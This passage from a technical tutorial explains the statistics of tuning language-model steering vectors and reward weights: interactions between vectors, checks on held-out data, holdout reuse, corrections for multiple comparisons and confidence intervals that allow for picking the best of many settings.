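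Two-level designs can also miss good steering strengths. Trait scores often rise with strength and then fall, so strengths of 1 and 10 may both score badly even when 4 would work. Detecting a peak requires at least three levels.

### Adding several steering vectors

To steer towards two traits at once, a developer can add both vectors at the same layer:

h′ = h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂

Two steering vectors usually overlap, and their cosine measures by how much. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. If both vectors have length 1, the total push along the first one is

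α₁ + α₂ × cosine

*ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) measured these overlaps for five conversational tones in Llama 3.2 3B. At layer 14, the vectors for a concise and an expert tone had a cosine of −0.45, so they partly cancel. Those for a casual and an empathetic tone had a cosine of 0.46, so each strengthens the other. The table shows how this affects a developer who wants a push of 4 along both vectors.

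| Cosine | Push along each vector at strengths of 4 | Strengths needed for a push of 4 | Length of the combined push |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.45 | 2.2 | 7.3 | 7.6 |
| 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| 0.46 | 5.8 | 2.7 | 4.7 |

Raising the strengths can compensate for the cancellation, but the combined push is then almost twice as long as the push for one trait, which makes broken text more likely. Vectors can also differ in length. In another set of traits, the longest vector was 2.8 times as long as the shortest at layer 7, and different traits had the longest vector at different layers. If a developer adds such vectors at equal strengths, the longest one dominates the combined push.

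The pushes from two vectors add up exactly, but their effects on behaviour don't, because the share of answers that show a trait follows an S-shaped curve. On the curve used earlier for a single vector, a trait appears in 5% of answers without steering and 51% at a push of 3. Adding a second vector with a cosine of −0.45 and a strength of 3 reduces the push to 1.65 and the share to about 21%, a drop of about 30 points. Alone, the second vector lowers the share only from 5% to 1%, a drop of about 4 points, so the interaction is about −26 points. But whether two quantities interact depends on the scale of the score. If the developer measured the same results as log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), there would be no interaction.

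Subbiah and colleagues tuned vectors for writing styles separately and then combined them in four ways:

- add both vectors at full strength after removing the part of the second that overlaps with the first
- apply each vector at a different layer, at full strength
- average the two vectors, each multiplied by its own tuned strength
- scale both vectors to length 1, average them and multiply by one common strength.

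With two vectors, trait scores were 15.7 to 40.1 points lower (out of 100) than with each vector alone. Under the first two methods, which keep the full strengths, scores fell by 27 to 29 points in Qwen2.5-7B and 16 to 19 in Llama 3.1 8B. Coherence also fell under these two methods. The tuning target was an average of at least 75 for each vector alone, but pairs averaged only 37 to 41 in Qwen and 48 to 56 in Llama.

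Using one common strength gave much more coherent text, with averages of 76 to 97, but trait scores still fell by 20 to 40 points. Part of this loss is dilution, because averaging two vectors halves each one's contribution. With four vectors, each contributes a quarter as much, and most methods produced little or none of the intended styles. Coherence rose as more vectors were averaged, which also fits dilution. Subbiah and colleagues suggest raising the common strength with the number of vectors.

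ORBIT rotates activations instead of adding the vectors to them. It finds the subspace that contains all the traits' directions, then rotates the part of each activation in that subspace towards the traits that the current token opposes. The rotation keeps the activation's length the same, although an optional extra push can change it. For traits such as deception and empathy in Llama 3.2 3B, adding vectors raised the judge's score by 1.3 points out of 10 with one trait, 0.7 with two and 0.4 with three. ORBIT raised it by 2.6, 2.3 and 1.8 points.

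With three conversational tones at once, however, plain addition scored slightly higher than ORBIT in two of the three models. ORBIT steers at every layer, while developers usually add vectors at only a few, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the rotation.

A developer who wants to combine four steering vectors can test all 16 on-off combinations on 50 questions each, which takes 800 answers. The developer can then see which pairs interfere before tuning the strengths together. Testing every combination of five strengths per vector would take 625 settings instead of 16.

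### Finding interactions in a completed screen

If a screen has already tested many combinations, a developer can look for interactions in its results. Functional ANOVA splits the score into an overall average, a part for each quantity and a part for each combination:

f(x₁, x₂) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₁₂(x₁, x₂)

Here f₀ is the average score over all settings, and f₁ is the average score at each value of the first quantity, minus f₀. The interaction f₁₂ is what remains. The method then divides the variance among these parts. In Chauhan and colleagues' results, the training algorithm accounts for 51% of the variance in the four scores, the token weight for 16%, and their interaction for 33%.

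These shares include noise. In the running example, which has one score per setting, most of the noise ends up in f₁₂. If all 110 settings were equally good and their errors independent, the interaction would still account for about 77% of the variance on average. A simple check is to split the questions into two halves and compute f₁₂ on each, since real interactions should appear in both.

Wever, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *HyperSHAP*, divide a gain in score among the quantities that produced it. One version compares a default setting with a chosen one and scores every mixture of the two. For two quantities, its interaction term is the difference of differences. The Shapley value of a quantity is its own effect plus an equal share of every interaction it takes part in. In the earlier example with two layers and two strengths, moving from 70% to 78% gives

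layer: −4 + 18/2 = +5 points

strength: −6 + 18/2 = +3 points

The two values add up to the gain of 8 points, but they don't show that each change does harm without the other. A developer should therefore also look at the interaction.

Another version measures tunability, the best score a developer could reach by tuning only some of the quantities. In the same example, tuning the layer alone or the strength alone gains nothing, while tuning both gains 8 points, so the whole gain comes from their interaction. Functional ANOVA instead measures how much scores vary, and a quantity can cause a lot of variation even when its default is already the best value and tuning it would gain nothing.

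Wever and colleagues applied HyperSHAP to four collections of conventional hyperparameter-tuning problems. They found some interactions among more than three hyperparameters, but those among up to three explained nearly all of the results. They also built a deliberately flawed optimiser that tuned each hyperparameter separately, which handled individual hyperparameters well but missed gains that depended on combinations. For one language model, tuning either the learning rate or the momentum brought a similar benefit, but tuning both brought less than the sum of the two separate benefits, which is a negative interaction.

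If testing every mixture would take too many training runs, developers can use a surrogate, such as the statistical model that Bayesian optimisation fits. Wever and colleagues examined one such model during a search of about 6,000 evaluations. After the first 1% (about 60), it showed large interactions because its estimates were still uncertain. It soon identified the most important quantities but needed far more evaluations to estimate the interactions correctly. Interactions that a surrogate finds after a few dozen training runs are therefore only suggestions for further tests.

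The winner's curse also inflates tunability, because tunability uses the highest score among many. If all 110 settings in the running example were equally good, with independent errors, the raw scores would show an apparent gain of about 8 points from tuning the strength, 12 from tuning the layer and 16 from tuning both. The errors alone would make both quantities look worth tuning and create an apparent negative interaction of 3 to 4 points between them.

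## Checking the winner on fresh data

After screening many settings, a developer can estimate the winner's true score by testing it on data that wasn't used to choose it. What they learn depends on what is new in the test, how large the test is and how often they have already used it.

### Scoring one setting or the whole screen

The developer splits the data into training, selection and held-out sets, then scores the winner once on the held-out set. The result is an unbiased estimate of that setting's true score. It doesn't show how well the same screen would do if repeated with different selection questions, which might produce a better or worse winner.

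Nested cross-validation estimates the average true score of whatever the screen picks. With 100 questions divided into five parts, it works as follows:

1. Set aside one part (20 questions).
2. Run the whole screen on the other 80 questions and pick a winner.
3. Score that winner on the 20 questions.
4. Repeat until each part has been set aside once, then average the five scores.

Suppose the five rounds pick strengths 4, 4, 5, 4 and 7, which score 75%, 70%, 65%, 80% and 65% on the questions set aside. The average, 71%, estimates the score a developer gets by running this screen on 80 questions and using the winner, rather than the score of any one strength. The developer then runs the screen once more on all 100 questions to choose the setting to use. That winner should on average score slightly above 71% on new questions, because it was chosen with more data.

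Nested cross-validation takes a lot of compute when every round requires new training. In a steering screen with a fixed vector, the developer can generate the answers for all 110 settings and 100 questions once, and a program can then repeat the four steps on the table of results. The same works for reward weights, because the selection questions don't affect training. But if the vector comes from the same 100 questions, the developer has to rebuild it in each round without the questions set aside.

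### A bias as large as the differences between methods

Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, compared nested cross-validation with a common shortcut. They tuned two hyperparameters of a kernel ridge regression classifier on 13 datasets. In the shortcut, they chose the hyperparameters once, using all the data, and then estimated the error by ten-fold cross-validation with those values fixed. In the nested version, they chose the hyperparameters again in every fold. In the shortcut, the test examples have already influenced the hyperparameters, even though no model is tested on its own training examples.

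The table shows four of the datasets. The last column gives the gap between the best and worst of three classifiers when Cawley and Talbot tuned each separately for every training set. All figures are error rates or differences in percentage points.

| Dataset | Shortcut | Nested | Bias | Gap between classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 26.28 | 27.47 | 1.19 | 0.22 |
| Thyroid | 3.74 | 4.28 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
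| German credit | 24.00 | 24.22 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Ringnorm | 1.57 | 1.61 | 0.04 | 2.79 |

The shortcut gave a lower error on all 13 datasets, and the bias was more than twice its standard error on 11 of them. On seven datasets, the bias was larger than the gap between the three classifiers. A researcher who used the shortcut for only one classifier could easily have picked the wrong classifier as the best. Most of the biases were small in absolute terms, with a median of 0.2 points.

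A second experiment shows that fresh test data alone doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Many earlier studies had tuned hyperparameters on the first five training sets of each benchmark, then used the median values for all 100. The three classifiers were statistically indistinguishable when Cawley and Talbot tuned hyperparameters separately for each training set, but kernel ridge regression became significantly better than the other two when they evaluated it with the medians instead.

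The advantage persisted on artificial data where no test example was used in tuning. The median of five choices is less noisy than a single choice, so the score reflected a more careful tuning procedure than a user with one training set could follow. The medians helped most when the selection score was noisiest, which hid the weakness of a poor tuning method. To compare two steering methods fairly, a developer should therefore repeat the whole tuning procedure for each, using as much data as the method will have in normal use.

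Cawley and Talbot also found that tuning more hyperparameters can make a model worse. They gave each input feature its own hyperparameter instead of one shared by all features. The larger model can reproduce the simpler one, so its best possible setting is at least as good. On a heart-disease dataset with 13 features, the selection criterion improved from 42.6 to 37.0 (lower is better), but the test error rose from 16.7% to 22.8%. The larger model was significantly better on only one of the 13 datasets. A reward with many separately tuned weights may carry a similar risk.

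### How many questions a confirmation needs

To check whether the winner beats the default, the developer tests both on the same new questions. Under the earlier formula, the measured gain has a standard error of √((q − Δ²)/n), where q is the share of questions on which exactly one of the two settings gives the right answer and Δ is the winner's true gain.

A two-sided test at the 5% level requires a measured gain of at least 1.96 standard errors. For 80% of tests to reach that threshold, the true gain must lie another 0.84 standard errors above it, which makes 2.8 in total. Solving for n gives

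n ≈ 2.8² × (q − Δ²)/Δ²

With q = 10% and Δ = 3 points, this is 7.85 × 0.0991/0.0009 ≈ 864 questions. The usual test uses a threshold calculated as if the true gain were zero, which raises the variance slightly, so it needs about 870. The table gives the number for other cases.

| True gain | 5% of answers differ | 10% differ | 20% differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3,920 | 7,850 | 15,700 |
| 3 points | 430 | 870 | 1,740 |
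| 5 points | 150 | 310 | 630 |

The steering studies described earlier used far fewer questions. Hundia and colleagues used 50 for the final test, and Subbiah and colleagues used five per combination for tuning. By the same approximation, a 50-question test would detect the 3-point gain only about 10% of the time. If exactly five answers differ and all five favour the winner, an exact test gives p = 0.0625, which isn't significant. Kelkar and colleagues' sets of 150 questions could reliably detect a gain of about 7 points.

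Fifty questions are enough to confirm a large effect, such as the rise from 24% to 98% that steering towards short-sightedness produced in Gemma, but too few to choose between two good strengths. Small test sets also make rankings unreliable. *MS MARCO* (2021) describes a leaderboard for document search with 5,793 public queries. On 45 private queries with the same kind of labels, the leading system came third or fourth on average when the researchers resampled the queries. Its rank varied widely with so few queries, so the drop is weak evidence of overfitting.

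A large confirmation set requires little computation in a steering study, because the developer tests only two settings on it. Testing both on 870 questions takes 1,740 answers, compared with 5,500 for the original screen. Writing or collecting that many questions may be harder, but a much smaller set, such as Hu and Tang's 64 unused questions, gives results too noisy to judge a single run.

### What has to be new

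A confirmation test reveals only errors that come from something the developer has changed since the screen.

| What is new | What the test can reveal |
|---|---|
| Questions of the same kind | The winner suited the selection questions by chance |
| Training seeds | The winning weights had a lucky training run |
| Judge | The winner appealed to one judge's preferences |
| Task or model | The setting works only where the developer tuned it |

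Testing on new questions is usually enough for a steering strength that the developer will use on the same model and task. With reward weights, testing the same trained model on new questions doesn't remove the effect of a lucky seed. In the earlier example of four equally good sets of reward weights, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points between seeds, the winning model is about 0.7 points better than the average model trained with its reward weights. It will keep that lead on 10,000 new questions because it is a better model.

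A developer who releases that particular model keeps the benefit of its lucky seed, so the score on new questions is the right one to report. If they use the weights to train another model, or recommend them to others, the expected advantage disappears, and they need to retrain with new seeds. The average of three new runs has a standard error of 0.4 points. To detect a true gain of 1 point over the default weights in 80% of tests, the developer needs eight or nine new runs with each set of weights.

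Subbiah and colleagues' tests on summaries and emails showed that a drop is hard to explain when the task and the judge change together. A developer should therefore test new questions first, keeping everything else the same.

### How repeated use wears out a held-out set

If a held-out score is disappointing, the developer may change the steering strength and test again on the same questions, which turns the held-out set into another selection set. Even without seeing the questions, the developer gradually learns from the scores which settings suit those questions.

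*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on competition leaderboards that shows how much repeated scoring on the same data can inflate a result. Suppose a leaderboard scores yes-or-no answers to 4,000 items, and a participant submits 400 random sets of answers. Each scores about 50%. The participant keeps the sets that scored at least 50%, roughly half of them, and combines them by majority vote on every item. By a normal approximation, the combined answers score about 57%, but on new items they would be right only half the time.

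Picking the best of the 400 sets would give only about 52%. Combining them inflates the score more because each set fits the leaderboard's items slightly better than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. Blum and Hardt prove that the inflation from this attack grows in proportion to √(k/n) for k submissions and n items. For a list of settings fixed in advance, it grows only with √((log k)/n). A developer who tests many small changes on one held-out set and then combines all those that seemed to help is doing something similar, even without intending to cheat.

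### Revealing less with each look

The Ladder is Blum and Hardt's method for slowing this down. A program holds the test data and stores the best score it has released. It releases a new score only if that score beats the old one by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so the developer learns only that the change wasn't clearly better.

In the version without a fixed margin, a new setting must beat the best score so far by one standard error of the paired difference. With 870 questions and 10% of answers differing, this is about 1.1 points. If the best score so far is 74%, the developer sees 74% for a setting that scores 74.6%, but sees the actual score for one that scores 75.5%. With a fixed margin of η, the released score can rise at most about 1/η times, which limits how much the developer can learn about the data. Blum and Hardt prove that the error of the best released score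 then grows only with the cube root of log(kn)/n, where k is the number of settings tested and n is the number of questions.

In simulated attacks with 4,000 labels, the ordinary leaderboard became strongly biased, while the Ladder's scores stayed within the range expected from chance. Rerunning 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality competition through the Ladder gave nearly the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard. That competition had little overfitting to begin with, so the result shows that the Ladder does little harm, but not that it helps. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a flaw in the Ladder that can cause severe overfitting when the test set is small, so the Ladder is a poor safeguard for a set of 50 questions.

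Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose a reusable holdout called Thresholdout. It starts from a score that the developer already has, which in a screen can be the score on the selection set, and compares it with the held-out score:

1. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold plus some random noise, the program returns the selection score.
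2. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out score with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
3. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

With a threshold of about 2 points, if a setting scores 78% on the selection set and 77% on the held-out set, the check usually returns 78%. The developer learns only that the scores roughly agree, so a successful check uses up almost none of the held-out set's value. If a setting scores 86% on the selection set and 71% on the held-out set, the check returns a number near 71%.

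The mathematical guarantee needs far more data than a steering study has. Suppose a developer wants 100 answers that are all within 5 points of the truth, with 95% probability, and allows up to five failed checks. With the constants in Dwork and colleagues' theorem, this takes about 28 million held-out examples. If the developer fixed the 100 settings in advance, a standard bound would give the same guarantee with about 1,660 examples. The theorem covers the worst case and its constants are loose, so smaller sets may work well in practice, but the guarantee would not apply to them.

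Dwork and colleagues also describe a simpler method, SparseValidate, which returns only yes or no and limits how many checks may fail. A developer can imitate it by asking someone else to keep the held-out questions and report only whether a setting meets a threshold agreed in advance.

### Why Kaggle's test sets lasted

Large competitions suggest that ordinary reuse does much less damage than these attacks. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, divides each test set in two. Participants see their scores on the public part throughout the competition, and the private part decides the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

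The competitions showed little overfitting. In 33 of the 34 scored by accuracy, public and private scores rose together and stayed close, and the one exception had a non-random split. In one of the four largest accuracy competitions, public scores among the top tenth of submissions were about 1 point too high. The clearest other exceptions had very little independent test data: one had a public test set of 90 examples, and the other had about 4,000 recordings from only seven people.

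Individual participants can still overfit. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a particle-physics competition with almost 2,000 participants, in which one team adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. The team finished first on the public leaderboard but eighth on the private one. *MLE-bench* (2024), a benchmark that tests AI agents on past Kaggle competitions, also found some overfitting to the public leaderboards, so it uses the private ones.

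*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) offers one explanation for the lack of overfitting. The study compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a benchmark with 50,000 test images. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. The particular choice of test images tends to raise or lower similar models' scores together, so picking the highest score gains less from chance. Models from automated searches on a smaller image benchmark were also more alike than their accuracy alone would explain.

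But the size of the test set matters more. With 50,000 images, a standard bound guarantees that 257,397 models chosen in advance all score within 1 point of their true accuracy, with 95% probability. Similarity raises that number about fourfold. The formula for shared errors shows what the same similarity would do in the running example. Suppose 110 equally good settings agree on 85% of the questions. The winner's score is then too high by about

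- 10 points with 50 questions
- 2.4 points with 870 questions
- 0.3 points with 50,000 questions.

The Kaggle results are therefore reassuring for a developer who compares similar settings on thousands of independent test questions of the intended kind. They provide little evidence about a set of 50 questions, or about thousands of questions that all come from a few templates. Mania and colleagues leave open whether models are as similar in other kinds of classification. Kaggle's participants also know that the private score decides the prize, so they have a reason not to optimize for the public score.

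Blum and Hardt suggest another explanation. If people use the test set only to check whether a new model is well above the previous best, they are in effect following the Ladder. A developer who reacts to every half-point change can't rely on this.

### When splitting the data doesn't help

All these checks depend on the developer measuring the winner on the held-out data. Sometimes a statistical model predicts the winner's score instead, and then splitting the data may not reveal the error.

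Suppose a developer tests strengths 1 to 4 and gets trait scores of 20%, 35%, 50% and 65%. A straight line fits these scores perfectly and predicts 95% at strength 6. To check this prediction, the developer splits the questions in half, fits a line to each half, and uses one line to choose a strength and the other to estimate its score. Both lines predict about 95% at strength 6. But if the text becomes incoherent above strength 5, the true score at 6 might be 30%. The check misses this because both lines have the same wrong shape, even though the noise in the two halves is separate. More questions at strengths 1 to 4 would only make the developer more confident in the wrong prediction, while a test at strength 6 would reveal the mistake.

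Bastani and colleagues prove that errors of this kind can be arbitrarily large even if the model is accurate and stable on the existing data, the data come from a randomised experiment, and one half is used for choosing and the other for evaluating. Flexible models don't remove the problem, because they usually pull uncertain estimates towards zero to avoid overfitting, most strongly where data are sparse.

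For example, suppose a developer fits a statistical model to half the data and uses it to choose a steering strength for each type of question. On legal questions, many tests show that strength 2 lowers accuracy by 5 points. Strength 4 lowers it by 20 points, but few of the tests on legal questions used that strength, so the model shrinks the estimated loss to 2 points. The developer picks strength 4. The other half of the data also contains few such tests, so a second model fitted to it makes the same error and appears to confirm the choice.

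In a sample of 55 papers on data-driven decisions from the journal *Management Science*, Bastani and colleagues found that all but two evaluated their decisions with a predictive model. Such papers often have no alternative, because nobody can observe what would have happened to a patient under another treatment. A developer, however, can run the same question at any steering strength. They can use a Bayesian optimiser's predictions to decide which setting to try, but should report the setting's measured score on new questions.

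## Correcting for many comparisons

A developer doesn't always have fresh questions for a confirmation test, and may want to draw conclusions from the screen itself. Suppose they compare each of the 110 steering settings in the running example with the unsteered model (the baseline) and calculate a p-value for each. This is the probability of a gain at least as large as the measured one if the setting were truly no better. If no setting is better and the tests are independent, each p-value has a 5% chance of falling below 0.05. The chance that at least one does is

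1 − 0.95¹¹⁰ ≈ 99.6%

On average, five or six useless settings will look significant. The smallest of the 110 p-values averages 1/111, or about 0.009. A p-value that small would be fairly strong evidence from a single planned test, but here chance alone produces it.

### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive among a set of tests. The Bonferroni correction keeps it at or below 5% by requiring each p-value to be below 0.05 divided by the number of tests. With 110 tests, that threshold is 0.00045, so a gain must exceed 3.3 standard errors instead of the 1.6 needed for a single test. The correction doesn't require the tests to be independent, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their probabilities. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2012) incorrectly write in *Why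 We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons* that it implicitly assumes independence.

Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, gives the same protection as Bonferroni with less strict thresholds. The developer sorts the p-values of all m tests, compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold. The thresholds can rise because each result accepted as real leaves one fewer test that could produce a false positive. Any result that passes Bonferroni also passes Holm, and Aickin and Gensler (1996), in *Adjusting for multiple testing when reporting research results*, call Holm's method "uniformly better".

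Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling False Discovery Rate*, control a different quantity. If R results look significant and V of them are false positives, the false discovery rate is the average of V/R, with V/R counted as zero when R is zero. To keep this rate at 5%, the developer sorts the p-values and finds the last one that satisfies

p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ i × 0.05/m

where i is its position in the list. That result and all those with smaller p-values count as significant.

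The table applies all three methods to made-up p-values for eight settings.

| Setting | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 |
| B | 0.007 | 0.0063 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 |
| C | 0.020 | 0.0063 | 0.0083 | 0.0188 |
| D | 0.024 | 0.0063 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 |
| E | 0.035 | 0.0063 | 0.0125 | 0.0313 |
| F | 0.045 | 0.0063 | 0.0167 | 0.0375 |
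| G | 0.300 | 0.0063 | 0.0250 | 0.0438 |
| H | 0.620 | 0.0063 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Six settings look significant without a correction, but only A does under Bonferroni. Holm's method adds B and stops at C. Under Benjamini-Hochberg, A to D are significant. C misses its own threshold, but D meets its threshold, so every setting above D in the table also counts as significant.

The lecture notes *HDS 2. False discovery rate* show the trade-off on a larger scale, in an example where the true effects are known. An unadjusted threshold of 0.05 gives 139 discoveries, of which 49 are false. The Bonferroni correction gives 27, none of them false. A threshold that keeps the share of false discoveries below 5% gives about 75, of which 3 are false.

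Benjamini-Hochberg suits a first screen that passes several settings on to a further test, where a few false positives do little harm. A claim about the single best setting needs control of the family-wise error rate, because a 5% false discovery rate applies to the whole list of selected settings, not to the top one alone.

### Using the dependence between settings

In a real screen, the tests aren't independent, because all the settings are scored on the same questions and compared with the same baseline score. Bonferroni is still valid but stricter than necessary. If all 110 settings gave identical answers, there would be only one test, and the ordinary threshold of 0.05 would be enough.

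A test of the maximum bases its threshold on how large the biggest of the 110 gains would be by luck alone, given how correlated the settings' results are. The next table assumes a standard error of 6.5 points for each gain. The last column shows how often a setting that is truly 20 points better than the baseline would pass.

| Method | Gain required | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 11 points | 92% |
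| Bonferroni | 22 points | 40% |
| Maximum test, gains correlated at 0.5 | 20 points | 50% |
| Maximum test, gains correlated at 0.9 | 15 points | 76% |

Sharing a baseline can by itself produce a correlation of 0.5 between the comparisons, which helps the maximum test only a little. The test helps much more when the settings behave alike.

The developer needs each setting's result on every question and can then estimate the threshold with a bootstrap, which simulates new data from the existing results:

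1. For each question and setting, record +1 if only the setting is right, −1 if only the baseline is right, and 0 otherwise.
2. Average these differences over the questions to get each setting's gain, and divide the gain by its standard error to get a test statistic. Leave out settings whose answers never differ from the baseline's.
3. Subtract each setting's average gain from all of its differences, so that no setting has an advantage.
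4. Toss a coin for each question. If it lands tails, reverse the signs of that question's differences for every setting.
5. Recalculate the 110 statistics with the same standard errors and write down the largest.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 about 10,000 times.
7. A setting's corrected p-value is the share of repeats in which the largest simulated statistic is at least as large as its own.

Step 4 preserves the dependence because one coin toss applies to all the settings. If the developer tossed a separate coin for each setting, the threshold would rise almost to Bonferroni's.

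A permutation test uses the same steps without step 3. It treats the setting and the baseline as interchangeable on each question, so a coin toss decides whether to swap their answers. The test is exact for a single setting but approximate when many settings share a baseline. The bootstrap is also approximate, and with 50 questions and 110 settings the approximation may be poor.

The developer can gain some more power by removing the settings that pass and repeating the test on the rest, since the largest of fewer statistics tends to be smaller. *The sequential rejection principle of familywise error control* (2012) proves that this controls the family-wise error rate for a broad class of tests. Holm's method improves on Bonferroni in the same way.

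For reward weights, resampling the questions leaves out the noise from training seeds, so useless weights can still look significant.

### Which setting is best, and by how much

These corrections help test whether any setting beats the baseline. They don't show which setting is best or how large its advantage is. Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg can all shorten the list of significant results, but they don't change the order of the p-values. If all gains have the same standard error, the setting with the highest score has the smallest p-value before and after correction, so a developer who has to choose one of the 110 settings will choose the same one either way.

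To estimate the winner's advantage, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2024), in *Inference on Winners*, construct confidence intervals that allow for the selection. Their conditional interval uses the fact that the winner must have scored higher than the runner-up. If the errors are independent and normal, the winner's score x comes from a normal distribution with the part below the runner-up's score r cut off. For a true score μ and standard error e, the chance that a winner scores at least x is

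P = [1 − Φ((x − μ)/e)] / [1 − Φ((r − μ)/e)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The value of μ that makes P equal to 0.5 is an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low. The values that make P equal to 0.025 and 0.975 are the ends of a 95% interval.

Suppose the winner of the 110 settings scores 80%, with a standard error of 6.5 points. If the runner-up scores 64%, the corrected estimate is still about 80%, because the winner would almost certainly have won anyway. If the runner-up scores 78%, the corrected estimate falls to 67%.

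| 95% interval for the winner | Runner-up at 78% | Runner-up at 64% |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 67 to 93% | 67 to 93% |
| Conditional | 2 to 91% | 66 to 93% |
| Projection | 57 to 100% | 57 to 100% |
| Hybrid | 54 to 91% | 66 to 93% |

The conditional interval is nearly useless when the best options are almost tied, which is common in a screen scored on 50 questions. *Valuing Winners* (2026) explains that the interval can become infinitely long in this case. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) shows the same weakness in a related test, which accepts the winner only if its p-value is below 0.05 times the next smallest p-value. In the list of eight settings, A would need a p-value below 0.05 × 0.007 = 0.00035, so it fails this test although it passes Bonferroni.

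The projection interval is wide enough to cover all 110 true scores at once with 95% probability, so it covers the winner's too. It stays wide even when one setting is clearly ahead. The hybrid interval starts from an even wider projection interval, with 99.5% coverage, and applies the conditional calculation only to true scores inside it, so it is never longer than that projection interval. When the winner is clear, the hybrid interval is close to the conventional one. Andrews and colleagues recommend the hybrid interval as the default, and the conditional interval only if a developer needs the 95% guarantee to hold for each possible winner separately, not just on average over the winners the screen might pick.

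They tested the methods on US neighbourhoods selected for children's later incomes. Across 50 areas, the selected neighbourhoods appeared to raise a child's adult income by 12.3 percentile points on average. The hybrid estimate was 10.3 points and the conditional estimate was 8.2. The intervals averaged 1.1 points wide for the conventional method, 3.6 for the hybrid and 21.5 for the conditional.

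In another example, a job-training programme raised earnings by more than $6,500 at the best of 13 sites, but the estimated effect at 12 later sites was −$1,135. In simulations based on the original trial, conventional 95% intervals contained the best site's true effect only about 80% of the time. In the real data, however, correcting for selection changed the best site's estimate by at most $3, because the other sites' estimates were so much lower. The winner's curse alone therefore couldn't explain the failure at the later sites, so a drop on retesting can have other causes.

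The hybrid method requires approximately normal estimates with a known covariance, and, as *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) points out, its interval never quite matches the conventional one, however far ahead the winner is. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) finds that the hybrid method gives shorter intervals than a competing method in every simulated case. In *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) add random noise to the selection. They report that this gives shorter intervals than existing methods and selects winners nearly as good as the top scorers.

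Shrinkage also gives an estimate and an interval. If the settings average 60% and their true scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, the winner's expected true score is about 67%, with a 95% interval from 60 to 75%. This interval is much narrower than the hybrid interval because it uses the scores of all 110 settings to estimate which true scores are plausible. However, it relies on the true scores following the assumed normal distribution. In simulations based on the neighbourhood data, which a normal distribution fitted imperfectly, Andrews and colleagues found that such intervals contained the true value between 1% and just over 80% of the time, depending on the area.

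### SIREN: reporting after an adaptive search

These intervals start from a fixed list of options. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, consider searches that invent new prompts or programs as they go. Their method, SIREN, takes the shortlist left at the end of such a search and tests it on questions that the search never used:

1. Split these questions at random into two halves.
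2. Score every candidate on one half and turn the scores into weights, with higher weights for higher scores.
3. Score the candidates on the other half and take the weighted average.
4. Repeat with ten random splits and average the results.
5. Use a bootstrap with one random multiplier per question to calculate a confidence interval.

The last step works much like the maximum test, but it also accounts for how each question affects the weights. The theory assumes independent questions, a fixed shortlist and weights that change smoothly with the scores. Picking the top candidate violates the smoothness assumption, because a tiny change in scores can change the winner. In simulations with near-ties, 95% intervals for the top candidate contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time, while SIREN's contained it 93.7 to 96.0% of the time.

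Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on 11 language models with maths and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark. They tuned the prompts with random search or the prompt optimiser DSPy. The table shows how many percentage points each reported score lay above or below a reference value for SIREN's weighted average.

| Questions and search method | Top score on all questions | Top candidate, scored on the other half | SIREN |
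|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, random search | +3.06 | +2.25 | −0.01 |
| Maths, DSPy | +1.43 | +0.67 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.17 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.08 | −0.20 |

The top score was correct in 109 of 176 cases about whether the tuned prompts beat the default, and SIREN was correct in 167. But these comparisons favour SIREN, because the reference uses SIREN's weighting rule. In these experiments, a candidate that scores 40% gets only 11% more weight than one that scores 30%, so SIREN's result is close to the plain average of the shortlist. The best candidate may truly be better than that average. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the differences partly reflect the choice of rule.

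Comparing the two middle columns shows the inflation better because both rules select the top candidate, but only the first scores it on the same questions used to select it. The gap is 0.7 to 0.9 points in all four rows, so most of the 3.06 points in the maths test with random search come from comparing a top candidate with a near-average one. A developer who plans to use only the top candidate would need much more uneven weights for SIREN to estimate its performance.

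### Correcting a leaderboard by resampling

Xu and colleagues estimated the inflation on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard directly from the table of results, without separate test questions. Their method draws random sets of tasks from the benchmark and ranks the models again on each set. It then measures how far each new winner's score exceeds the same model's score on the full benchmark. Averaging this excess gives the correction

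correction = √(m/N) × average excess

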